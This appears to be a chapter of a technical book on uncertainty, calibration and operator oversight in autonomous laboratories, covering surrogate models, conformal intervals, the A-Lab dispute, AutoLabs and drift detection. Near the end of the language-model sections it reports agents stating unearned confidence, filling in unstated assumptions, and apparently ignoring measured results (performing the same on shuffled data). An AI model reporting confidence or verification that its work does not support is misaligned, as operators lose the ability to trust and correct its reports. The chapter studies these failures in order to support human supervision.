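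The uncertainty band can include impossible yields. For example, a prediction of 97% with a standard deviation of 4 points gives a 90% interval from about 90% to 104%. Snapp and Brown recommend modelling a transformed yield in such cases, such as arctanh(2y − 1), where y is the yield as a fraction. An interval of 0.6 either side of the prediction on that scale converts back to about 91% to 99%. A measured yield of exactly 0 or 100% has no finite value on this scale, so the software must first change it to a value slightly above 0 or below 100%.

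### Deep ensembles

Fitting a Gaussian process gets slower as runs accumulate, and Snapp and Brown warn that this can eventually hold up the laboratory. Neural networks handle large data sets better, but an ordinary one gives a prediction without any measure of its uncertainty. A deep ensemble provides that measure by training several networks, often five or ten, on the same data from different random starting points and comparing their predictions. The predictions are similar where there is plenty of data, but tend to diverge elsewhere because the data constrain them less.

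Suppose five networks predict yields of 68, 74, 71, 79 and 63% for a candidate, and each also estimates a scatter (standard deviation) of 2 points. The ensemble's prediction is the average, 71%. The variance of the five predictions, 29.2, represents the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the average of their scatter variances, 4, represents the aleatoric part. The total variance is 33.2, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.8 points.

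The five networks are trained on the same data, so they have the same gaps and can all agree closely on a wrong answer. The spread among their predictions can also overstate or understate the uncertainty, so it needs to be checked against experimental results.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction takes the predictions of any model and builds intervals from its past errors. The simplest version goes as follows:

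1. Set aside 19 finished runs that the model never trains on.
2. Have the model predict each of them, and note how far off it was in either direction.
3. Sort the 19 errors from smallest to largest and take the 18th. Suppose it is 6 points.
4. Put 6 points either side of each new prediction, so that 72% becomes 66% to 78%.

If the new run resembles the other 19, the 18th-smallest of their errors gives an interval that contains the new result at least 90% of the time. This is because the new run's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are ranked together, and in 18 of those places it is no larger than the 18th-smallest old error. With n runs set aside, the rank is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.

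The method works even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor, though a poor model gets wide intervals. This version gives every candidate an interval of the same width. Another version gives wider intervals where the model is less sure, by dividing each error by the model's standard deviation before sorting and then multiplying the result by the standard deviation for each new candidate. In both versions the 90% is an average over all runs, so the intervals may contain the true result much less often for one type of run.

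All this assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 20 runs could be reordered without changing the probabilities. Drift violates this assumption because it makes old runs differ systematically from new ones. An optimiser also violates it, because it chooses each run based on earlier results and favours candidates with high predictions, some of which are high only because of prediction errors.

An extreme case shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true yield of 60%, and the model's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. An interval of 8.2 points either side of each prediction will contain the true yield for about 90% of the candidates. But if the optimiser picks the candidate with the highest prediction, that prediction will average about 72.5%, and its interval will contain the true yield less than 1% of the time. The effect is usually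 milder in practice, because surrogate models make similar errors on neighbouring candidates and acquisition functions also give weight to exploration.

Statisticians have two main ways to fix the method. The first reweights the old errors according to how likely the software was to choose each run. This requires the software to choose runs with known probabilities, but most acquisition functions take the top candidate. The second widens the intervals after each miss and narrows them slightly after each hit. This keeps the hit rate near 90% over a long series, but it gives no guarantee for tonight's 21 runs.

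### Checking the intervals against past runs

Whatever method produced the intervals, an operator can test them by counting how many results fall inside. Suppose the flow reactor has finished 40 runs, and the software saved a 90% interval before each one. About 36 results should fall inside if the intervals are well calibrated, but the operator finds only 28.

That is a warning even if every individual run looks plausible. If the intervals were correct and the runs independent, a count of 28 or lower would occur in only about one in 2,600 batches of 40 runs. A count of 33 or lower would occur in about one in ten, so it justifies little more than another look in a day or two.

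The check must use intervals the model predicted before each run. Once the model has trained on a result, its interval at those settings will usually contain that result, so the intervals will look reliable even if they aren't. The software therefore has to log each prediction when it chooses the settings. Runs with a known process anomaly, such as a bubble, belong in a separate count because their results don't show whether the model's intervals are reliable.

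The direction of the 12 misses helps to explain them. If they are split evenly above and below the predictions, the intervals are probably just too narrow. When errors follow a bell curve, intervals that contain 70% of results need to be about 1.6 times as wide to contain 90%, and the operator can apply that factor until somebody refits the model. If 11 of the 12 results were below the prediction, the model is predicting yields that are too high. The cause may be a weak reagent lot or the optimiser's tendency to select candidates whose yields the model overestimates, and widening the intervals would hide the bias without correcting it. A plot of predicted against measured yields makes such a bias easy to see.

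The timing of the hits matters too. Eighteen hits in the first 20 runs and ten in the last 20 also add up to 28, but they suggest that something changed halfway through. Repeating an early run at its original settings is then a quick way to find out whether the laboratory has drifted.

A high hit rate can also mislead, because an interval from 0 to 100% contains every possible yield but is useless. The display should therefore show the typical interval width alongside the hit rate. Even so, Chen and colleagues argue that calibration matters more than raw accuracy when instruments drift or protocols change. A model that is often off by 10 points, with stated uncertainty that reflects this, is easier to supervise than one that is usually within 3 points but gives no warning of larger errors.

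### The A-Lab dispute

Some measurements need interpretation before they become results, and the interpretation has its own uncertainty. The best-known example comes from the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which uses X-ray diffraction to identify the powders it makes. Each crystalline phase, a solid with a particular arrangement of atoms, produces its own pattern of peaks, and these patterns overlap when the powder is a mixture.

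*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the A-Lab interprets X-ray diffraction patterns. A neural network trained on simulated patterns identifies the likely phases. The software runs the network 100 times, each time with a random half of the connections in its last layers switched off. It selects the phase predicted most often and uses the share of runs that predicted it as the confidence. A second program then checks the answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a calculated pattern to fit the measured one as closely as possible.

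The 100 versions resemble a deep ensemble and share its weakness. They come from one network and one set of reference structures, so 95 votes out of 100 show only that the network is consistent within that set. Training on simulated patterns is a further risk. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) cites another network, trained on around 700,000 simulated patterns, that identified single phases with 98.5% accuracy but reached only 80% on experimental scans.

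The A-Lab team originally claimed, in November 2023, that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. Robert Palgrave of University College London objected almost at once. He and colleagues at Princeton later published a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluding that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

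The critique looked closely at 36 compounds that the A-Lab had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help. It found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the data very poorly | 18 |
| The refinement used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
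| The compound had already been reported | 3 |

The most common problem concerns disorder, where different metals share the same positions in a crystal at random. Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub> was predicted to have magnesium and nickel in separate, fixed positions, but in known materials of this kind the two metals are disordered. The ordered version should produce an extra peak at about 21.1°, and the A-Lab's data had none, so the sample was probably a variant of a known material. For an oxide of tin, antimony and lead, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical patterns, so the laboratory would have needed another kind of measurement to tell them apart.

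Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the diffraction data from published plots, and they do not claim their own fits are definitive. But they argue convincingly that showing a new compound fits the data is not enough if nobody has tried to fit known compounds.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had answered Palgrave's first objections in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he presented more data that in his view confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that the new evidence supported the presence of the right ingredients. That does not settle whether the compounds were ordered, because ordered and disordered versions of a compound can contain the same elements in the same proportions.

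A formal correction followed on 19 January 2026, according to the book *自主科學發現的時代* (2026). Szymanski and colleagues report in the correction that they re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive from diffraction alone. They dropped one further compound because the training data had included it by mistake. The total is now 36 of 57, or 63%, and these 36 are not the same set as the critics' 36. *UniLabOS*, written before the correction, still gives the old figure. The correction also explains that "novel" meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science, and the paper's title no longer includes the word.

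The critics largely won the argument about novelty. The two sides still apply different standards to whether the A-Lab made its targets, because the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. The team's own re-analysis confirmed 90% of the cases that the software had called successes. That rate is respectable for choosing the next experiment but too low for announcing a discovery. Li (2026) similarly argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that evidence from such a laboratory can support the claim that it made a target under stated criteria, but does not automatically support a claim of novelty.

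Part of the remedy is to report the rival explanations, as Dara does. Fei and colleagues, who include members of the A-Lab team, present this program. It starts from known phases that contain the sample's elements and adds them one at a time, up to five by default, as long as each addition improves the fit by a set amount. It then ranks all the combinations that fit well, so that an expert or a further measurement can decide between them.

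If a dashboard shows only "target phase, 92% confidence", the operator has little reason to check the result. It is more useful to show "The target and a mixture of two known oxides fit equally well", because the operator then knows which possibilities to distinguish between. The flow reactor's yield measurement can also be ambiguous, because an impurity that leaves the chromatograph at the same time as the product will count towards the yield. If a record yield depends on a single chromatograph peak, the operator should have the sample analysed by a second method before believing it.

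### What a language-model agent's confidence is worth

A language-model agent may have no surrogate model behind its choices. If it writes that it is 90% sure a protocol is correct, that figure is part of the text it generates and may not match how often such statements are right. The laboratory can check this the same way it checks intervals, by counting how many of the last 40 statements made with 90% confidence were right, which should be about 36. Until a laboratory has such a record for its own tasks, the operator should not treat the figure as a probability.

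Comparing repeated answers is a little more useful, mainly when they disagree. *From Prompts to Protocols*, a 2026 study of an agent for laboratory automation, found that most of the agent's errors came from making assumptions when it should have asked the scientist. In one case, the agent assumed that a balance did not need zeroing. The resulting protocols were syntactically valid, so a syntax check would not have caught these errors. The study proposes generating several protocols in parallel and analysing where they differ. If three of five protocols zero the balance and two do not, the operator knows to decide whether zeroing is needed.

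Repeating a question does not reveal a misreading if the model makes the same one each time, so five identical versions may all be wrong. AutoLabs, a system developed at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), turns plain-language instructions into commands for a liquid-handling robot. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) asked the system to add ethylene carbonate from a 1% stock solution. Models without step-by-step reasoning treated the stock as the pure chemical. A 500-microlitre sample at 0.2% needs 100 microlitres of such a stock, but with that mistake it would get 1 microlitre and be a hundred times too weak.

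### AutoLabs and its self-checks

Panapitiya and colleagues tested 20 configurations of AutoLabs on five experiments of increasing difficulty, ten times each, and compared the output with expert-written protocols. The largest gain came from replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3-mini throughout a team of cooperating agents, which cut the error in chemical amounts by 83%. In the best configuration, the typical error was about 3% of the range of correct amounts. Both models are now old, so these error rates may not apply to current agents.

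AutoLabs can also check its own protocol in one of two ways before the robot receives it. Guided checks, which go through common mistakes one by one, such as a wrong vial array, improved the choice of steps. In unguided checks, the agent looks for any mistake and revises the protocol until it finds none, up to five times. These checks reduced the error in chemical amounts by 37% in the simplest configuration and by more than half in the others, but they also introduced unnecessary additions of water. The unguided checks used a reasoning model even when the rest of the system did not, and Panapitiya and colleagues think this probably explains much of the gain.

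The agent's judgment that no mistakes remain only determines when it stops checking, so a dashboard should not label it "verified". Some errors survived both kinds of check, and they tended to occur where the instructions left out a detail. The agents omitted a final cooling step to 25 °C about half the time when the description didn't include it, but almost never when it did. It would help the operator to see every value the agent filled in itself, marked as an assumption.

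Human help sometimes made the results less accurate. Three data scientists and software engineers answered the system's questions but did not correct its mistakes. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the system did worse with their answers than with a standard reply telling it to use its best judgement. A vague answer from someone who does not know the chemistry can be worse than no answer, so a question about stirring speeds should go to someone who can answer it.

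AutoLabs produced more accurate protocols in most of the experiments when it worked with an engineer who was an expert in the robot, although one person is too few for a general conclusion. The engineer still overlooked missing stirring commands and cap settings assigned to the wrong plate. Rock-Torcivia (2026) adds in *Inside AutoLabs* that one unnoticed delay step disabled a timed experiment, and that the physical robot fully executed only two of the five experiments.

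An expert is also useful after something has gone wrong. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), an agent working with dye and water noticed that a result did not match its expectation. It reported the discrepancy with a hypothesis, and the human operator then found the root cause. In a second case study in the paper, the agent found the cause itself.

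The AutoLabs engineer mostly missed errors in routine settings, which are easy to overlook while concentrating on the chemistry. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest leaving these details to automated validation and the experiment's design to the expert. In the flow reactor, a program could confirm that every heating step has a flow rate and a cooling step, while the operator considers whether the reagents can withstand 120 °C.

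## Signs that a campaign has stalled or is searching the wrong space

A campaign can fail without setting off an equipment alarm, even when every run succeeds. Suppose the flow reactor's best yields need a reagent ratio of 2.6, but somebody capped the search at 2. The pumps deliver the right volumes and the results fall within the prediction intervals, but the best yield stays at 74%. The optimiser cannot detect the problem because it only compares candidates inside the space it was given. A campaign may also fail because it is maximising the wrong quantity, or because the acquisition function keeps returning to one small region.

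The way a campaign records failures can also misdirect its search. *La Agente Óptima* describes a campaign that mixed ethanol with a surfactant to produce droplets that meet a surface at a contact angle of 65°. The campaign script recorded every failure as 180°. After the platform failed to make a 60% ethanol mixture, the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Two later failures, at 30 to 36% ethanol, were close to the best results so far and occurred because a backlight had shifted slightly, but the model still received 180° for both.

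After reviewing the results, the agent proposed treating failed measurements as missing data. The operator approved, and a new campaign started from the 18 valid observations. Overall, the best angle fell from 71.4° to 68.1°, and a final run at the highest feasible ethanol level gave 67.8°. The agent concluded that 65° was probably out of reach with those two reagents. That is plausible, but nobody tried other reagents.

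If the conditions caused a run to fail, for example when a synthesis doesn't produce the target material, the result shouldn't be labelled as missing data, because the optimiser should learn to avoid those conditions. The dashboard should therefore let the operator record whether the chemistry or the measurement failed. One method, floor padding, gives a failed run a poor score, typically the worst value measured so far. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review, describes simulated tests in which floor padding alone improved results faster than floor padding with an added program that predicts failures. The added program made the search more cautious, which does the most harm when the best conditions lie close to those that fail.

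### Reading the progress line

Operators can easily read too much into a flat stretch on the progress chart. Suppose the software picked its runs at random. After n runs, the chance that the next m bring no new best would be:

n / (n + m)

If runs are chosen at random, the chance that m new runs fail to beat the best of the first n is n/(n + m), because the best of all n + m runs is equally likely to be any one of them. After 36 runs, a night of 21 would bring no new best 63% of the time, and after 200 runs, 90% of the time. An optimiser should beat random choice early in a campaign, so a second night without a new best is a mild warning, but a tenth night without one is very little evidence of a stall.

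The largest expected improvement among the candidates is a more informative sign. If it has fallen to 0.2 percentage points while repeated runs scatter by 2 points, the model predicts almost no further gain in the current space. If the model is sound, the operator can end the campaign or change the space. The optimisation service in *La Agente Óptima* stores the acquisition function's value with every suggestion, along with the model's prediction and uncertainty, so a dashboard could plot this trend without extra calculation.

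### Six campaign settings

Snapp and Brown turned the lessons of their two-year campaign into a scheme for operators. It lists six settings that an operator can change during a campaign and four plots that show when to change them. The examples below are for the flow reactor:

| Campaign setting | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Range of conditions searched | Allow reagent ratios up to 3 instead of 2 |
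| Performance metric | Maximise product per hour instead of yield |
| Surrogate model | Use a model that can represent an abrupt drop in yield |
| Acquisition function | Give more weight to uncertain regions |
| Method of finding the acquisition function's maximum | Evaluate more candidates before choosing one |
| Data used to train the model | Train only on runs near the best yields |

The fifth setting exists because the software has no formula for the best candidate, so it has to evaluate a sample. With ten possible values for each condition, the flow reactor's three conditions give 1,000 combinations, but seven conditions would give ten million. Snapp and Brown recommend spreading a first set of candidates across the whole space and then placing a second set around the best of them.

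The sixth setting is there because a model that has to fit thousands of mediocre results may fit the few excellent ones badly, even though more data would normally be expected to improve a model.

The laboratory does not pause for any of these decisions and runs with the old settings until the operator changes them. Snapp and Brown describe this as the operator taking part in the loop "without being in the loop".

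### Four plots that suggest what to change

**Response scatter plots** show the measured result against one condition at a time, with the newest run highlighted. If the best results lie at the edge of the range, the operator should widen it. In the flow reactor, five top yields at ratios between 1.9 and 2.0 would suggest that the cap of 2 is too low. Some limits can't be moved, however. In Snapp and Brown's campaign on 3D-printed structures, the best results for one material property lay at the limit of what known materials offer, which they took as a target for developing new materials.

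**The parity plot** shows predicted against measured results, so perfect predictions lie on a diagonal line. The newest point should use the prediction from the model that chose the run. The older points flatter the model, because it has already trained on them. Even so, several patterns are useful:

| Pattern | Likely problem | Setting to change |
|---|---|---|
| No clear trend | The model cannot yet predict what will do well | Acquisition function, towards exploration |
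| Almost every point within one noise standard deviation of the diagonal, where about 65% should be | The model is fitting noise | Surrogate model |
| Errors unevenly distributed around the diagonal | The model has a built-in bias | Surrogate model |
| Predictions level off while measured results keep rising | The model is smoothing away a narrow peak | Training data |

Snapp and Brown saw the last pattern in their own work. A model trained on 13,250 runs predicted about 0.7 for many of the best structures and badly underestimated the newest one. Retraining it on 4,060 runs near the best results improved its predictions in that region. Retraining on only 410 runs made the model worse, and it greatly underestimated measurement noise, so an operator can also discard too much data.

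**The proximity plot** shows how far earlier runs are from the newly chosen candidate. One way to measure the distance is to divide the difference in each condition by that condition's length scale:

distance = √[(ΔT/l<sub>T</sub>)² + (Δf/l<sub>f</sub>)² + (Δr/l<sub>r</sub>)²]

Here T is the temperature, f the flow rate, r the reagent ratio, and each l a length scale. Suppose the nearest earlier run differs by 4 °C, 0.1 millilitres a minute and 0.1 in ratio, and the length scales are 10 °C, 0.5 millilitres a minute and 0.5. The distance is about 0.5, so the optimiser is refining a known region. A distance of 3 would mean it is exploring.

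Refining one region can be right, but an optimiser that does so for days may need a different acquisition function. One common function, the upper confidence bound, has an explicit setting for how much to favour uncertain candidates. In Snapp and Brown's version, it adds λ times the variance to the predicted result. Suppose two candidates have predicted yields of 70% and 65%, with standard deviations of 2 and 15 points. With λ at 0, the optimiser chooses the first. With λ at 0.05, they score 70.2 and 76.3, so it chooses the second.

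The same plot can reveal a poor surrogate model. If runs within about two length scales of the candidate gave widely different results, the model is treating dissimilar conditions as similar. The length scales tend to shrink as data accumulate, so distances from different weeks are hard to compare.

**The performance gamut** plots every result on two axes, the metric being optimised and a second property. It also shows the predictions for the candidates the software has just considered. If these predictions are sparse, the software should evaluate more candidates.

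The second axis helps the operator judge whether the campaign is maximising the right metric. Suppose the flow reactor's best yield is 85% at 0.5 millilitres a minute, and another run gave 78% at 1 millilitre a minute. At the same reagent concentrations, the faster run makes 84% more product per hour, so yield is the wrong metric for an operator who cares about output.

People sometimes change the metric on purpose. *La Agente Óptima* reports a RoboChem-Flex campaign in which the first 20 valid runs balanced yield against a "green score" for using less light and reagent. The operator then asked for yield alone, and the agent carried the data over to a new campaign. The next run raised the best yield from 48.5% to 58.8%, but the green score was 74.4 instead of 82.5. Someone who sees only the yield chart would call this a breakthrough, although part of the gain may come from the change of goal.

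Snapp and Brown present their scheme as a set of heuristics and didn't test whether operators with the four plots run better campaigns than those without them. A parity plot with 40 points is also much harder to read than one with 13,250.

Some evidence suggests that fixing an optimiser's settings can improve its results. *Diagnosing and fixing common problems in Bayesian optimization for molecule design* (2024) reports that a basic optimiser reached state-of-the-art results on a benchmark after three common problems were fixed. The paper describes itself as a very limited pilot study. It did not test the fixes separately, and its benchmark had no measurement noise.

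### The AI advisor at Argonne

An operator with two other machines to look after can't study four plots after every run. *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, called an AI advisor, that does part of this work. The team used it with Polybot, a robotic laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory, to improve a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons.

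Polybot varied the solution's concentration, the temperature and speed at which it deposited the polymer, and features of the surface underneath. It then built transistors from the films and measured how well they moved and stored charge. As results came in, the advisor tracked progress, compared how well different algorithms performed and analysed which conditions mattered most, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *"AI adviser" accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials*. The advisor sent its findings to the scientists through a live stream.

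The advisor warned that progress was faltering and suggested another algorithm. The scientists switched to it, and the transistors performed significantly better. The advisor also found that deposition speed contributed most to the improvement, and the scientists widened the range of speeds they were testing. The campaign finished after 64 runs, out of more than 4,300 possible combinations of conditions.

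Published accounts differ on what triggers the advisor's warning. Argonne refers to diminishing improvements, while Jie Xu, who led the study, says in *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control* that the advisor looks for a decline in performance. A dashboard should show which of the two it has detected, because slower gains are normal as a campaign approaches an optimum, but a run of worse results may mean that the search has moved to a poor region or that the equipment has drifted.

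The main result Dailing reports is a 150% increase in how well the polymer conducts ions and electrons together, compared with polymers made by the previous leading technique. That increase reflects everything Polybot and the scientists did differently, so it does not isolate the effect of what changed after the advisor's warning.

The improvement in the film after the warning also has several possible causes, because the scientists changed the algorithm, widened a range and collected more data. A scientist with an ordinary progress chart might have made the same switch, perhaps earlier. The campaign does show that software can prompt people during an experiment, and that they can act on the prompt and get better results afterwards. To measure the advisor's contribution, researchers would need to repeat the campaign several times with the advisor, with charts alone and with no changes.

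### When falling uncertainty is a bad sign

The advisor reacted to results that had stopped improving, but uncertainty can reveal a different kind of stall. *Post-Experiment Forensics and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions in Explainable Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy* (Liu, Ziatdinov and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on a microscope that scans a surface with a fine probe. A quick scan produces an image of the whole sample, and the software then chooses where to take slow, detailed measurements. It uses deep kernel learning, in which a neural network condenses each small patch of the image into a few numbers and a Gaussian process predicts the measurement from them.

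Liu and colleagues propose that operators watch a learning curve, which shows the model's average uncertainty across the image and how much it varies from place to place. In one of their campaigns, a clear bend in the curve suggested that the model had encountered a new kind of behaviour. They also recommend plotting the measurement locations on the image. A cluster in one part may mean, for example, that the instrument is tilted rather than that the sample is interesting there.

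They also calculate regret by subtracting the final model's prediction from the model's prediction at each step. Regret shows when the model learned most, but the operator cannot know its final value until the campaign ends.

*Unraveling the Impact of Initial Choices and In-Loop Interventions on Learning Dynamics* (Slautin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that a smooth fall in average uncertainty can mean a campaign has stalled, even though it looks like steady progress. The team simulated many campaigns on existing measurements of a lead titanate film. In normal campaigns, average uncertainty fell unevenly, with sharp peaks when the microscope found an unusual structure. In stalled campaigns, it fell smoothly while the measurements clustered around a few spots and left most of the sample unexplored, which the team calls "exploratory stagnation".

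The smooth uncertainty curve makes sense because the model keeps measuring patches similar to those it has already measured. Each result matches its prediction, so the uncertainty shrinks a little. A surprising patch would change the network's predictions for the whole image, and the uncertainty would jump.

Between 10 and 25% of the simulated campaigns stalled, regardless of which of three methods chose the starting points. A stall could last more than 30 runs, until the software had measured every location near where it was stuck. In the flow reactor, 30 runs would take 20 hours.

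An operator should look at the map and the curve together. A smooth curve alone doesn't show whether a campaign has found the true optimum or is stuck at a local one, because runs tend to be similar and produce few surprises in both cases. The campaign is more likely to be stuck if the map shows that most of the space is still unexplored.

### Trying to free a trapped search

Slautin and colleagues then tested two interventions. They ran 15 simulated campaigns for each of two acquisition functions and made two copies of each campaign after 20 runs. One copy continued unchanged, while in the other an intervention set the next five locations before the optimiser resumed. Without intervention, 3 of the 15 campaigns stagnated under each acquisition function.

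The first intervention excluded the area around the trap. It freed two of the three stuck campaigns when the acquisition function chose the most uncertain location. With expected improvement, it freed one but trapped two others that had recovered without it, so the number of stuck campaigns rose from three to four. In at least one of the successes, the intervention only sped up the escape, because the unchanged copy of the campaign escaped on its own after 40 runs.

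The second intervention directed the search to a chosen region. It freed all three campaigns that targeted uncertainty when the measured values in that region were higher than in the trap, but only one of them when the values were lower. With expected improvement, only a region with higher values worked, because that function prioritizes better results over novelty.

The numbers are very small, and the researchers could pick good and bad regions only because they already had all the measurements, whereas a real operator would have to guess. Still, the results suggest that the remedy should match the acquisition function. Moving an optimiser that uses expected improvement to a mediocre new region may achieve nothing.

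Adding data at random may not help either. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, simulated a search in which the model's predictions stabilised while it ranked a broad region A above a better, more remote region B. In 19 cases selected because the model made this mistake, ten random observations never corrected it. One observation near B corrected 13 of the 19, and five corrected all of them. The researchers already knew that B was better and where it was. The operator of the flow reactor lacks that knowledge, but can use five of a day's 36 runs to test a specific doubt about the model, in a promising region that the optimiser has not been sampling and that random runs may miss.

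### Chasing noise and imposing preferences

An operator who watches all these charts has many chances to mistake random variation for a real change. Suppose the yields in the flow reactor vary around a constant average with a standard deviation of 6 points. Nine times a day, the operator compares the average of the latest four runs with that of the previous four. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. A fall of 5 points or more will therefore appear about once a day by chance, and an operator who changes the model each time will never learn which model works.

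Operator preferences that skew the search are harder to spot. A chemist who expects high temperatures to help may widen the temperature range and leave the reagent ratio alone, and later results will come mostly from the region the chemist already favoured. But the choice of goal properly belongs to the operator, such as whether yield mattered more than the green score in the RoboChem-Flex campaign.

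Liu and colleagues accept that people are slow and heavily biased when they choose measurements. They propose that people occasionally set policy, such as which acquisition function to use, and let the software choose each measurement. People then have fewer chances to react to a single result, but one bad policy decision affects many runs.

Snapp and Brown also warn against automatically deleting outliers, because an exceptional material is likely to look like one. They find it easier to justify excluding a run for its location in the search space than for its result, unless other evidence shows that the run went wrong. An operator following this rule would not discard a yield just because it was inconvenient.

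Argonne's *AI/AE accelerates electronic polymer discovery* makes the stronger claim that the advisor reduces cognitive bias. One campaign can't establish that, because it would require comparing people's decisions with and without the advisor. According to Dailing, Xu argues that AI makes poor decisions when data are scarce and that experienced researchers do better. They may know useful chemistry that is absent from the data, but noise is also easiest to mistake for a pattern in a small data set.

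Leaving the controller alone has risks too, especially if it is a language model. *La Agente Óptima* cites a catalyst campaign in which a language model concentrated on a narrow group of formulations and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. Given the same 160 experiments, a team of experts explored more widely and found a catalyst that was more active on average. In another study it cites, agents performed about the same when the measured results were shuffled before they received them, which suggests they were relying on prior knowledge and learning little from the experiments. An operator could run the same check on past data before trusting an agent with a long campaign.

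As a precaution, the flow reactor's operator could write down in advance what would justify a change, and then change one campaign setting at a time. The operator could also alternate between runs chosen under the old and new settings for a day, which gives 18 runs each. With the same 6-point scatter, the difference between their averages would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, less than half that of the four-run comparison. If the new setting is meant to explore, average yield is the wrong measure, because exploring usually lowers it for a while. The operator should instead compare how well the model predicts new results.

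## Detecting conditions the model was not trained on

A surrogate model learns from runs made with particular reagents, equipment and settings, and its reported uncertainty may not increase when one of these changes. A distribution shift is a change between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the training data. Different shifts appear in different data, so the operator first needs to know which data to check.

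### Three kinds of shift

If a chemist switches the flow reactor to a new solvent, the model has no data on how that solvent affects the yield. Statisticians call this kind of change in the inputs covariate shift.

If the tube contains a solid catalyst that slowly loses activity, settings that gave a 74% yield last week might give 66% today. The inputs are the same, but the relation between input and result has changed, which statisticians call concept shift.

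The third possibility is that the detector has lost sensitivity, so the chromatograph shows a yield of 70% when the reaction is still producing 74%.

| Shift | Example | Visible from inputs alone? | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | New solvent | Yes, if the software records the solvent | Distance from earlier runs |
| Changed relation between input and result | Ageing catalyst | No | Repeating an earlier run |
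| Changed measurement | Drifting detector | No | Measuring a stored sample of known composition |

The stored sample can separate the last two cases, which repeating an earlier run can't do alone because the reported yield falls in both. If the stored sample reads the same as last month while the repeated run reads low, the reaction has changed. If both read low by the same proportion, the detector is the likely cause.

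One shift can look like another when an input is not recorded. For example, software that doesn't store lot numbers can't distinguish a weak reagent lot from an ageing catalyst.

Such changes are normal in a long campaign. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* lists depleted source materials, changing chamber surfaces and ageing samples among the causes, and calls for reference experiments to check whether old results are still usable. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that operators must use measurements, not the optimiser's confidence, to detect drift. It recommends including stable reference materials, controls and blanks (samples that contain none of the product) among the campaign's experiments. In the flow reactor, a product peak in a blank would suggest residue from an earlier sample.

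The checks also need to compare readings taken under similar conditions. *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) studies 13,910 measurements from 16 chemical sensors exposed to six gases. It defines drift as a change in a sensor's response, relative to a stable reference period, after allowing for recorded factors such as the gas and its concentration. Allowing for these factors is hard when they also change over time. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) describes a 16-month gas-sensor experiment in which the sensors' baselines jumped between sessions. The jumps often coincided with a change of gas because the experimenters presented the gases in batches.

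An optimiser creates the same confusion. If it raises the temperature from 80 °C to 110 °C in the same week that the detector drifts, operators can't tell from the campaign's data how much of the change in yield came from the temperature. A control run repeated at fixed settings throughout the campaign lets them separate the effect of temperature from the drift.

### Scoring a single run

The simplest measure of how unfamiliar an input is is its distance from the nearest earlier run, with each condition divided by its length scale as in the proximity plot. This distance keeps growing as inputs move farther from earlier runs, whereas the standard deviation of a Gaussian process levels off after about two length scales. Many programs instead use the distance to the fifth or twentieth nearest run, so that one stray run doesn't make its surroundings look familiar.

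Nearest-run distance ignores how conditions usually vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

D² = (x − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (x − μ)

Here x is the new run, μ the average of the earlier runs, and Σ their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each condition and how strongly each pair moves together. With only two conditions, the formula becomes:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

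where a and b are the distances from the two averages in standard deviations, and r is the correlation.

Suppose the earlier runs had an average temperature of 80 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C, and an average reagent concentration of 0.5 M with a standard deviation of 0.1 M. The hotter runs usually used more concentrated reagent, and the correlation between temperature and concentration is 0.8.

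| Run | Deviations from average | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 90 °C, 0.6 M | +1 and +1 | 1.1 |
| 90 °C, 0.4 M | +1 and −1 | 10 |
| 110 °C, 0.8 M | +3 and +3 | 10 |

If the earlier runs follow a bell curve, 99% of similar runs will score below 9.21. The run at 90 °C and 0.4 M is above that limit, although neither value is unusual alone. With separate limits for temperature and concentration, the run would have passed.

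The 9.21 limit assumes that the averages and the correlation are known exactly. When the software estimates them from 40 runs, the correct limit rises to about 11.0, so a score of 10 no longer triggers a warning. With 200 runs, the limit is about 9.5. The method also assumes that the earlier runs form a single cluster. If they form two, a new run in the empty space between them is close to the average and scores as familiar, but the nearest-run distance would flag it.

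The last two rows of the table have the same score but suggest different problems. Engineers who monitor chemical plants separate such cases with two statistics. They first use principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated readings with a few combinations, called components, that capture most of the normal variation. Then they calculate:

T² = Σ t<sub>i</sub>²/λ<sub>i</sub>

Q = Σ (x<sub>j</sub> − x̂<sub>j</sub>)²

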